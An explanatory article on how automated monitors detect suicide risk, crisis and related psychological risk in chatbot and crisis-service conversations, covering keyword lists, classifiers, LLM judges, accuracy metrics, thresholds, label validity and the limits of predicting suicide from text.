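# What automated monitors can and cannot detect about psychological risk in long conversations

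## How a monitor works and how its accuracy is measured

Automated monitors for psychological risk are programs that read what people write to chatbots, crisis lines and health services and flag signs that the writer may be in danger. Often the sign is one plain sentence, which is fairly easy to detect. Detection is harder when the signs are spread over several messages. In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot on Monday how to find a home for an elderly cat. On Wednesday she asks how to put her savings in her brother's name. On Friday she mentions that she has left her choir, and on Saturday that she slept well for the first time in months and feels oddly calm. On Sunday she wants help with a letter for her niece to open in eleven years, when she turns eighteen. Chatbots often get messages like each of these. She may only be moving abroad, but a friend who had heard all five would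 probably call her that evening.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also says in describing its research grants on wellbeing that someone in distress may not mention self-harm at first, and that the need for caution may become clear only over a long conversation.

Psychological risk here covers four conditions. The first is suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent) and non-suicidal self-injury (deliberately hurting oneself without intent to die). The second is acute crisis, when someone needs help from another person within minutes or hours. The third is delusion (a fixed false belief) and mania (a state of abnormally high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas). The fourth is unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses nearly the same headings, and describes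 dependence as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

### Four kinds of monitor

The oldest kind of monitor is the keyword list. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes one used at Cerebral, an American online mental health care company. The list held 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts", and the software reduced each word to its dictionary form so that "ran" and "runs" both matched "run". In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages. The list flagged 9,795 of them, and about one in twenty of those was a real crisis. It also missed patients who wrote that they were "tired of being alive" or wanted to "not exist", because those phrases were not on it.

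Matching words also produces false alarms, since "I have no suicidal thoughts" contains the word "suicidal". The rule table in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) therefore includes filters for negation, for news stories and other people's self-harm, and for slang that uses a high-risk word. Each filter fixes one kind of false alarm but can also cause the software to dismiss a message that shows real risk.

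A trained text classifier learns from examples which wordings matter. It turns the text into numbers, combines the numbers into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. Cerebral's classifier computed the numbers from phrases of one to five words, giving a phrase a higher number if it was frequent in the message and rare across all messages. A logistic regression then added up the numbers in a weighted sum and converted the sum into the score, a probability between 0 and 1. It learned the weights from 1,202 messages that people had labelled. Newer classifiers mostly use embeddings instead, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Tired of being alive" and "suicidal" can therefore get similar lists even though they share no words.

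OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a classifier that any developer can use. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories. Three of them cover content that promotes or depicts self-harm, statements by a speaker who is harming themselves or intends to, and instructions for self-harm. A short story that depicts self-harm can score high in the first category and low in the second. OpenAI warns that developers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them when it updates the model.

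Such a classifier has to infer its labellers' rules from the examples they labelled, so changing the rules requires new labels and new training. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives written criteria along with the text and returns a label, usually with its reasoning. Its operator can change what counts as risk by editing those criteria, without new labels or training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely available models of this type, says that they are slow and expensive to run over everything on a platform, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

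Operators use cascades mainly to save money. A first monitor that is cheap to run passes its flags to a slower, more careful second one. OpenAI uses this arrangement for self-harm: small classifiers pick out relevant content, and a reasoning model reviews it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot that uses the same arrangement. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. In Ash, an embeddings classifier tuned to miss very little screens what users write, an LLM checks its flags, and a confirmed flag brings up crisis resources on the screen. A cascade can't catch cases that its first monitor misses, so operators set that monitor to flag generously.

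A variant passes on the texts the first stage is uncertain about, rather than the ones it flags. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025), a small language model called BERT classifies the texts it is confident about, and several LLMs vote on the rest. On Reddit posts, where most suicidal talk is explicit, adding the LLMs slightly lowered the F1 score (a mark out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms), from 97.2 to 96.6. On a collection of indirect statements, adding them raised the score from 94.7 to nearly 100. The LLMs' extra computation seems worthwhile only when people express suicidal thoughts indirectly.

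### One message, one conversation, or a whole history

The Cerebral system scored each message separately. Such a monitor would not flag any of the five messages about the cat, the savings, the choir, the calm and the letter, however good its classifier was. One Ash user had made up a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for how close self-harm felt. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier raised no flag, but the chatbot's model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

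Other monitors reread the whole conversation each time a message arrives. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built a cascade of this type at the health company Sword Health and tested it on 400 simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled message by message. It caught 92% of the conversations that contained risk, but only 57% of the individual risky messages. Much of the gap comes from late flags. The cascade's first flag fell on the same message as the psychologists' first flag in 55% of the risky conversations and came later in another 35%, usually by two messages or more. This delay could matter a great deal to someone in danger, but a per-conversation score doesn't measure it, because a flag on the last message counts as much as a flag on the first.

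Even a monitor that reads the whole conversation loses that history when the user opens a new chat, as some users might do each day. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, at present self-harm and harm to others.

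### Measuring accuracy

Scoring a monitor requires a decision about whether each conversation is a true case, called the reference label. Clinicians usually make this decision. Suppose they read 200 conversations and judge 100 to show risk, a base rate of one half. The monitor is then run on the same 200.

| | Clinicians: risk | Clinicians: no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 90 | 20 | 110 |
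| Monitor does not flag | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 110, or 0.82. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so the same monitor's flags are much less likely to be correct when true cases are rare.

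The AUC uses the scores behind the flags. It is the share of all possible pairs of one case and one non-case in which the case has the higher score. The 100 cases and 100 non-cases make 10,000 pairs, so if the case scores higher in 9,200 of them, the AUC is 0.92. A monitor that scored at random would get about 0.50.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, the monitor and the clinicians agree on 170 of 200 conversations, or 85%. The clinicians see risk in 50% of conversations and the monitor flags 55%, so if both guessed at those rates, they would agree on 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 50% of conversations. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

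The same correction for chance applies to agreement between two clinicians, and it can lower the figure considerably. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT reply in a sensitive conversation was desirable. If they approved of about half the replies, that would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. The psychologists who worked with Areias and colleagues agreed more on whether a conversation contained risk (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) than on which message contained it (0.60).

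This kind of disagreement directly affects a monitor's measured accuracy. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist judged it so. When they switched to a majority vote, the positive predictive value for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, even though the monitor and transcripts were the same. The results for self-harm hardly changed, presumably because the psychologists rarely disagreed about it.

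Missed cases are even harder to count, because somebody has to find them. At Cerebral, nobody read all 102,471 messages. Specialists labelled the messages that the system flagged, staff reported any other crises they came across in their normal work, and every other message counted as a non-crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.993 for the keyword list, which is consistent with the four missed crises in their error analysis. But their table of messages shows 28 crises among those the list screened out, which would put the sensitivity at about 0.95.

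Stamatis and colleagues used a more careful method, in which clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. The clinicians found six true cases, all of which an LLM judge had flagged. That is a sensitivity of 100%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on which non-cases it is tested on. The Cerebral system had an AUC of 0.82 on its test set and 0.98 in live use, while its specificity at the same threshold rose from 0.12 to 0.97. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test set's non-crisis messages, some of which patients had sent in the week before a crisis and which were hard to distinguish from crisis messages. Messages from those patients can't be the full explanation, since by their counts they made up only 241 of the 820 labelled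 non-crisis messages. But all 820 contained a term from the keyword list, and most everyday messages don't. A monitor with an AUC of 0.98 on easy messages may be no better than one with an AUC of 0.82 on hard messages.

### Moving the threshold

The numbers in the table are for one threshold, say 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2, the same monitor might flag 98 of the 100 cases, but also 50 of the 100 non-cases. At 0.8, false alarms might drop to 5 while misses rise from 10 to 30. The AUC stays at 0.92 because changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. The right threshold can't be calculated from these figures alone, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case.

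Six clinicians, managers and data scientists at Cerebral said how many needless flags they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and after discussion the team settled on twenty. A missed crisis therefore carries a penalty of 20 and a needless flag a penalty of 1. If a message has probability *p* of being a crisis, the average penalty is 20 × *p* for ignoring it and 1 − *p* for flagging it. If the scores are true probabilities, flagging has the lower average penalty whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 0.048. On the team's actual data, the threshold with the lowest penalty was 0.01.

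Limited staff time can instead favor a stricter threshold. In their audit, Stamatis and colleagues ran an LLM judge four times on each conversation and used the number of votes to flag it as a rough score. For a September 2025 sample of 10,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed every conversation that got at least one vote and that Ash's own classifier had not flagged. Of these 276 conversations, 45 (16%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms, so the team required three votes for the December sample, also 10,000 conversations. This time, 35 of the 68 reviewed conversations (51%) were true cases. The team then went back to the September conversations with only one or two votes and found none in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources. That is reassuring about Ash's replies, but it doesn't show how many true cases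 the stricter rule would miss.

A threshold can also be wrong for months before anyone notices. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and says the company was adjusting the thresholds.

### A deployed example: the Claude.ai classifier

In December 2025 Anthropic described the suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, as a small AI model that scans active conversations. It looks for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic's published protocol also includes users who want to help someone else in distress. A flag brings up a banner with ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find local services, drawn from a directory that the company ThroughLine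 maintains for more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude. It can also offer a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, and users can dismiss it. After each showing, it does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to people who don't need it than miss someone who does, so it has in effect chosen a low threshold. The broad definition matters as much as the threshold, because a banner shown to a novelist drafting a suicide scene is a false alarm if the aim is to find people in danger, but a correct flag by Anthropic's criteria. Testers from Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, used accounts representing teenagers and saw Claude bring up crisis resources when they signalled self-harm, including the option to call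 or text 988, the American crisis line. It is harder to say how often the classifier misses quieter signs. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts banned accounts and appeals but gives no sensitivity or positive predictive value for the classifier, and the percentages in the December post measure the quality of Claude's replies, not the classifier's accuracy.

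## What text shows about a person's present state

Suppose a student writes to a chatbot, "I want to disappear and never come back." A monitor could be designed to assess whether the sentence expresses a wish to die, which any careful reader can judge. It could also be designed to assess her present state, meaning how she feels tonight or whether she has an illness such as depression, but somebody has to ask her to find that out. Or it could be designed to predict what she will do, which is much harder.

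The same flag can be right for one target and wrong for another, as with the banner shown to a novelist. A flag on the student's sentence is correct if the reference label comes from readers who see a wish to die in it, but it is a false alarm if the label comes from a questionnaire that shows she is homesick and not depressed. Every accuracy figure for a monitor therefore depends on who or what supplied the reference label.

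### What a score against each label proves

The least expensive way to get careful labels is to have people read the text and decide what it expresses. These readers may be psychologists, students or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 evaluation of how chatbots handle crises, also classifies what text expresses. It sorts single messages into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation, self-harm and anxiety crisis, or into "no crisis". A monitor that scores well against readers' labels can do the readers' job, which may be what an operator with millions of messages wants. But the score is not evidence about the writers' actual states, because nobody asked the writers about them.

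Some researchers label text without reading it. They count every post in a depression forum as depressed, or every user who has written "I was diagnosed with depression", and take their comparison group from elsewhere on the site. Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, pooled 36 studies, 20 of which relied on users' own statements or did not explain how they had established who was depressed. A high score against such labels shows that the monitor can tell two collections of text apart, but it may do so by topic, since people in a depression forum write about medication and therapists even in weeks when they feel well.

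Many social media datasets are circular because they use the same text to define depression and to predict it. This is one reason Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) excluded studies that used social media alone from *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* that when software assigns the labels, keyword matching ignores context and sentiment analysis can confuse sadness with depression.

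A questionnaire provides information that isn't in the text. On the PHQ-9, people rate from 0 to 3 how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. Researchers often count a total of 10 or more out of 27 as depression. A monitor that predicts this result from someone's messages has detected something about how that person describes their own state. This doesn't show that the person is ill, because the parent of a newborn could score several points for tiredness, poor sleep and poor concentration.

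In a clinical interview, a trained clinician asks about a person's symptoms, how long they have lasted, how much they disrupt the person's life and what else might explain them. Text-based predictions that closely match interview diagnoses are the best available evidence that text reveals illness. But an episode of depression lasts for weeks or months, so even a close match doesn't prove that a monitor can tell a bad night from an ordinary one.

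### Readers often misjudge what writers feel

Emotion researchers have measured the gap between text and state directly by collecting labels from writers and readers for the same text. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 people, who labelled the emotions they had expressed in their own posts. Three readers then tried to reconstruct the writer's answers for each of 1,440 posts. On an F1 scale from 0 to 1, readers matched one another at 0.57 but matched the writer at only 0.47. Taking a majority vote among the three readers raised the match with the writer only to 0.48, so the readers must often have made the same wrong guess.

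The gap was widest for joy, where readers matched one another at 0.82 and the writer at 0.58. Readers did much better when they correctly understood the event behind the post, but posts often leave that event out. Software that Bagdon and colleagues trained on the writers' own labels scored 0.51, about as well as the human readers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, using 729 posts and 28 possible labels. Kappa between the writers and outside annotators ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Five LLMs from 2023 and 2024 had a higher average F1 than the human readers, 0.40 against about 0.30. When they named an emotion, the LLMs were right about as often as people were, but they found half of the emotions that writers had reported, while people found about a quarter. For sadness and grief, which matter more for risk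 monitoring than most of the other labels, readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race did as well as the LLMs or better. Newer models would probably do better overall, but no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the post.

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), the experiment closest to a chatbot conversation, 179 Dutch speakers complained to what they believed were customer-service chatbots, but student workers wrote the replies. Outside annotators agreed fairly well with one another about the emotions in the participants' messages (an alpha of 0.61) but poorly with the participants themselves (0.21). In more than 70% of the cases where anyone reported fear or relief, only the participant did. By contrast, annotators often saw gratitude that participants had not reported, probably because the messages contained the words "thank you". The participants were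 acting out invented problems, so their feelings may have been milder and harder to see than real distress.

Agreement with observers can therefore overstate how well software detects what a writer feels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), two language models read transcripts of people speaking freely about themselves and other topics, and estimated how positive or negative the speakers felt. The models scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' ratings but only about 0.31 against the speakers' own, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They could hardly predict how calm or agitated the speakers felt.

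The estimates of positive and negative feeling were much better, at 0.6 to 0.8, when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. This is encouraging for crisis monitoring, since people in despair are usually writing about their own lives. But the same LLM that produced the best estimates of feeling also judged how much each subject mattered, so the finding needs to be replicated with human judges.

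### Depression

Depression is a better test case than passing emotion because clinicians agree on criteria for it. Three recent meta-analyses pooled studies of software that detects depression from text.

| | Phiri and colleagues | Fisher and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 36 | 50 | 11 (15 models) |
| Text | Social media | Interviews, written answers, messages, therapy | Interviews, diaries, messages, social media |
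| Labels | Any | Questionnaires, diagnoses or other formal measures | PHQ-9 or clinician's diagnosis |
| Main result | Correlation 0.63 | Accuracy 0.80 | Correlation 0.61 |
| Risk of bias | Not assessed | Assessed, with no clear link to accuracy | 7 models low, 6 unclear, 2 high |

The correlations run from 0 (the software's output is unrelated to the label) to 1 (a perfect match). All three reviews used the best-performing model from each study or dataset, so the pooled results somewhat overstate how well these models typically perform.

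Weak labels inflate the results much more. Among the studies that Phiri and colleagues pooled, the average correlation was 0.72 in the 20 without a validated measure of depression and 0.47 in the 16 with one. By the usual conversion formula, those figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.93 and 0.78. The labels may not explain the whole drop, because results were also much lower on private platforms such as Facebook than on public ones such as Twitter, and the studies with validated measures may have been more likely to use private platforms.

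With standard labels, software that reads people's writing seems to reach a correlation of about 0.5, well short of the 0.7 that weak labels suggest. Phiri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 with validated measures. Zhang and colleagues, who rejected 253 studies at the full-text stage for using weak labels, found 0.53 for the eight models that read what people had written. Their pooled correlation was 0.61, almost the same as the 0.63 for social media studies with labels of every kind, but nearly half of their models read transcripts of speech, mostly from clinical interviews.

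Results also vary widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85, which is from weak to very strong.

They also found that models did better against clinicians' diagnoses (0.69) than against the PHQ-9 (0.50), and concluded that the source of the label has a decisive effect. That is hard to establish from their table of studies, because all seven models with PHQ-9 labels used written text, while seven of the eight with clinicians' labels used transcribed speech. The difference could come from the label, the text or the people in the studies. At least two of the studies with clinicians' labels compared depressed patients with healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart from patients than the tired, worried or grieving people who also use chatbots.

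Fisher and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy depends on the type of text. Accuracy was 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.79 for text messages and similar communication, 0.75 for answers to open questions and 0.70 for conversations between therapists and patients, although only two studies covered therapy. In an interview, the software analyses answers to questions about mood, sleep and appetite, which a person asking a chatbot for help with a cover letter has not given. Over half of the studies in the wider review also used versions of one collection of interviews by a virtual interviewer, so many researchers have tested their methods on the same few hundred people.

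An accuracy of 0.80 also overstates how well the software detects depression, because most people in many of these samples were not depressed, and leaving them unflagged counts as correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this, and guessing scores 0.50. It was 0.71 in the 16 studies where it could be calculated. In one study in the review, a model that read emails from cancer patients to their care teams had an accuracy of 0.925, but it identified only 13% of the depressed patients, and its AUC was 0.54. Only 127 of the 4,070 patients were depressed, so a monitor that never flagged anyone would have had an accuracy of about 0.97.

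It is less clear how much using better models would help. Zhang and colleagues found a large advantage for deep neural networks, but most of those networks used transcripts and clinicians' labels. Fisher and colleagues found that modern language models and older statistical classifiers had the same average accuracy, 0.81. The reviews contain few LLMs and none of the current ones, so a large improvement remains possible. They suggest that what a person is asked to talk about matters at least as much as the software.

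### Suicidal thoughts on social media

Suicide research has the same problem with labels, and the consequences are larger. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 studies of models that use psychological information such as emotional language or signs of hopelessness. They rated 13 at high risk of bias and the other five at unclear risk. Many of the studies used small or unbalanced samples, never tested the model on independent data, or let information from the training data leak into the test.

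Two models in the review measure different things, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that one is better. One detects suicidal ideation in tweets, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.93. The other detects users at high risk of suicide, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.52.

The tweet model was tested on 2,400 single tweets, 379 of which annotators had labelled as expressing suicidal ideation. The model used the same words the annotators had read, so its score shows that it can reproduce their judgements. That is useful, but it doesn't measure anything about the people who tweeted. The user model classified 841 people, 92 of whom were at high risk according to the Columbia scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. It used no text, only the 177,220 images they had posted. Picking users at random would give a precision of 0.11,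 so the model's precision of 0.30 is a real but modest signal.

A model that classifies every tweet correctly could still be poor at identifying which users are at risk. Suppose only 30 of the 92 high-risk users had ever tweeted about suicide. A monitor that caught every such tweet would have a recall of 1.00 for tweets but a sensitivity of 0.33 for users. It would also flag some people who tweeted about suicide a year ago and have since recovered.

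Another model in the review is a fairer comparison for the tweet model. It used the posts of 1,002 users and was scored against the Columbia scale. Its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.75, depending on the model version and the level of risk. So images can't be the only reason for the image model's weak result.

The review also includes SAIPH, a model that researchers tested with both kinds of label. It combines signs of states such as loneliness and hopelessness in a user's tweets. Its AUC was 0.88 when annotation of the tweets had identified the suicidal users. In two groups of people who reported their own suicidal thoughts in surveys, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, and was 0.80 overall for more serious thoughts. One would expect a lower AUC with self-reports, but the groups also differed in other ways. The 0.80 result is among the more convincing in the review because these were new groups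 of people and the label came from outside the text.

### Triage at crisis text services

People who contact a crisis service usually do so to talk about their distress, so their messages should reveal more than ordinary posts do. The practical task is triage, or deciding who needs help first.

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, studied 1,348 conversations with krisenchat, a German text service for young people. Their classifier sorted conversations into three groups: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced involvement, such as choosing a method or making preparations. Its average AUC was 0.89 and its accuracy was 0.79. It was best at recognising conversations without suicidal thoughts (0.96).

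Three trained raters labelled the conversations by applying the Columbia scale to the transcripts. Nobody put the scale's questions to the young people themselves, so the AUC measures how well the classifier matched expert readers of the same text. The researchers also left out conversations that were too short to assess or ended early, and duplicated some of the rarer cases in the test set to even out the groups. The service should therefore not expect the same accuracy of 0.79 in ordinary use.

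It is harder to pick out the most urgent cases among people who are all talking about suicide. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,309 chats from Sahar, an Israeli service. In 312 of them, a volunteer and a supervisor had judged that the person might attempt suicide within hours or days and had called in the police or the online child protection bureau. The software counted phrases from lists for different psychological themes, and a logistic regression combined the counts. The model's AUC was 0.69. About 47% of its flags were correct, and it found 49% of the urgent chats.

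The difference between 0.89 and 0.69 doesn't show that the German software is better at triage. Its non-cases were easier to identify because many of its conversations involved no suicidal thoughts, while every Sahar chat did. It also used a neural language model instead of phrase counts.

At Sahar, the label recorded whether a volunteer had decided to escalate. Three psychologists later classified 600 transcripts without seeing the volunteers' labels, and their classifications agreed well with the volunteers' (a kappa of 0.73), so the decisions were not arbitrary. But a person in great danger whom the volunteer misjudged counts as a non-case, and so does a person who convincingly denied having a plan. Software with a perfect score would therefore make the same decisions as the volunteers, including the same mistakes.

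*Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) used a similar label for conversations at Crisis Text Line, an American service, based on whether they ended with an emergency service stepping in. Mentions of lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety were more typical of conversations that ended this way, and so was a texter who wrote more than the counsellor. The result for depressed mood conflicts with the one from Sahar, where conversations with language about depressive symptoms were less likely to be escalated. The two services may attract different people or have different rules for calling for help. A monitor that treats depressed language as a sign of urgency could therefore work at one service and fail at another.

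Both results do link escalation to talk of practical details, namely lethal means at Crisis Text Line and a specific plan and intent at Sahar. Crisis workers are trained to look for such statements, so it is unsurprising that the statements predict their decisions. A triage monitor can therefore help by finding them quickly in a long queue, even if it detects little about how the person feels.

### Hard cases

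The distinction between a text and its writer's state matters most when the text suggests a state the writer is not in. The examples below are invented.

| Case | Message | Suicidal thoughts in the text? | Writer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | "Lost my job and my flat this week. Living the dream." | No | Probably distressed |
| Hyperbole | "This spreadsheet is going to be the death of me." | Only if taken literally | Probably annoyed |
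| Song lyrics | A chorus about wanting to die, with no comment | Yes, the singer's | Unknown |
| Fiction | A scene in which a character writes a farewell note | Yes, the character's | Unknown, usually fine |
| Past event | "I tried to end my life at nineteen. I'm forty now and glad I failed." | Yes, but long ago | Apparently well |
| Calm plan | "I've picked the day. I feel peaceful about it." | Yes | In grave danger |
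| Concealment | "All good here! Can you look over my CV?" | No | In danger |

Hyperbole is the easiest of these, because most readers and modern language models recognise the idioms. Irony is harder to label. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which the sarcasm writers intended did not always match the sarcasm readers perceived. A monitor trained on readers' labels learns to detect what readers take as a joke. Some people joke about suicide because they are thinking about it, and if readers label those messages as humour, the monitor will learn to ignore them.

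A monitor can interpret lyrics or fiction correctly and still have no evidence of how the person who sent it feels. Someone who pastes a chorus may be asking what it means, or may be using it to express a feeling they can't put into their own words. A farewell note written for a novel can be identical to a real one. Context sometimes makes the purpose clear, such as twenty earlier messages about the plot. Otherwise, the quickest way to find out is to ask, which a chatbot can do but a monitor that only reads the conversation can't.

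Whether the message about the attempt at nineteen counts as a true case depends on how the label is defined. Readers told to mark any mention of a suicide attempt would count it, but readers looking for current suicidal thoughts would not. The writer might well score zero on the PHQ-9, which covers only the past two weeks. An old attempt still helps a clinician judge future risk, but it is poor evidence of a current crisis.

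A calm person with a suicide plan is the most dangerous case for a monitor that looks for distress. The message contains no sadness, anger or fear, so an emotion classifier might give it a reassuring score. The Sahar chats suggest that this is a practical problem. Language about a specific plan and intent raised the odds of escalation more than any other theme, with an odds ratio of 1.77 (above 1 means more likely). Language about emotional pain and depressive symptoms lowered them, with ratios of 0.87 and 0.81. All of these people were talking about suicide, so the lower ratios don't make emotional pain a good sign. A monitor should look for plans directly and should not discount them because the tone is calm.

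A monitor cannot detect risk that a person keeps out of their messages. García-Martínez and colleagues note that people at risk do not always use openly suicidal language, and Low and colleagues note more generally that someone may have a symptom and never mention it. Indirect signs such as hopelessness or withdrawal help identify some of these people, but not someone who writes only about a CV. An evaluation based on readers' labels will count this miss as a correct result, because the readers see no risk in the message either. A questionnaire or interview could reveal the miss if the person answers honestly.

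## Why detecting suicidal talk is not predicting suicide

Many monitoring schemes rely on the argument that a person has written about suicide, people who do so are at high risk of attempting it, and the service should therefore treat that person as high risk. A good monitor can establish the first claim, within the limits of what text shows. Even if the student who wanted to disappear has confirmed to a counsellor that she thinks about ending her life, researchers can test the rest of the argument only by following people like her for months or years and recording who attempts suicide and who dies.

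### How often suicide follows suicidal thoughts

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. People who had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment were more likely to die by suicide (odds ratio 3.4), but only 1.7% of them did so over an average of nine years. In groups outside psychiatric care, which probably resemble most chatbot users more closely, the figure was 0.3%.

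These figures are for deaths. Attempts are more common, so the student is more likely to attempt suicide than to die by it. But most adolescents who think about suicide do not readily attempt it, according to earlier research cited in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

People who have thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day are much more likely than others to die by suicide, but very few of them do. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a study in which more than 80,000 people answered the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of being dead or hurting themselves. Over four years, 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts nearly every day died by suicide, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who had none.

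The absence of suicidal talk is also weak evidence of safety. About 60% of the people who died in McHugh and colleagues' studies had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. Among those outside psychiatric care, nearly 80% had not. Some may have developed the thoughts later, since years could pass between the assessment and the death. Others probably hid them. Teismann and colleagues cite research in which 50–60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour did not disclose them. In other studies they cite, 11–17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

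This limits what better detection can achieve. Even if a monitor flagged every expression of suicidal thoughts and nothing else, nearly all its flags would be wrong as forecasts of suicide, and many deaths would still be among people it hadn't flagged. People may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a clinician, which could reduce the number of missed deaths, but these studies can't show by how much.

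The content of the thoughts does matter. The odds ratio was 8.5 in the four studies that recorded suicide plans or threats, compared with 3.2 in the studies that did not specify how far the thoughts had gone. Four studies are not many, but the result is consistent with the chats at Sahar, where volunteers were most likely to escalate when someone described a specific plan.

### Intent can change within hours

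A chatbot monitor reads tonight's message, whereas many of McHugh and colleagues' studies used an assessment from years before the death. They left open whether more recent evidence predicts better. It may well, but it goes out of date quickly. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), which is guidance for mental health staff, warns that suicidal impulses can shift in minutes and that many people who act on them may have had no plan or intention to do so even minutes earlier. By midnight, the student who wrote at nine o'clock that she wants to die might feel better, and someone who was asking for help with a CV at that time might be in danger.

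Predicting suicide over a shorter period also produces more false alarms for every correct warning, because fewer people die in that time. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using an assessment with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. It would produce about 77 false alarms for every correct warning over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. They assumed the assessment would be equally accurate over both periods. That is probably too pessimistic for a message in which someone says they plan to kill themselves tonight, but these studies don't show how much more accurate a prediction from such a message would be.

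### Machine learning with health records

Software can combine hundreds of facts about a person, so it might predict suicide better than suicidal thoughts alone do. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such software, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases. It included only suicide deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, and excluded studies of self-reported attempts or of suicidal ideation alone.

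Thirty-six of the studies were cohort studies, which take a whole group of people and look at who later becomes a case. The other 17 were case-control studies, which start from known cases and choose other people to compare them with.

| Outcome and design | Estimates pooled | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
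| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The positive predictive values are calculated using the base rates in the cohort studies, many of which followed psychiatric patients. Among the general public, where base rates are lower, a much smaller share of flags would be correct.

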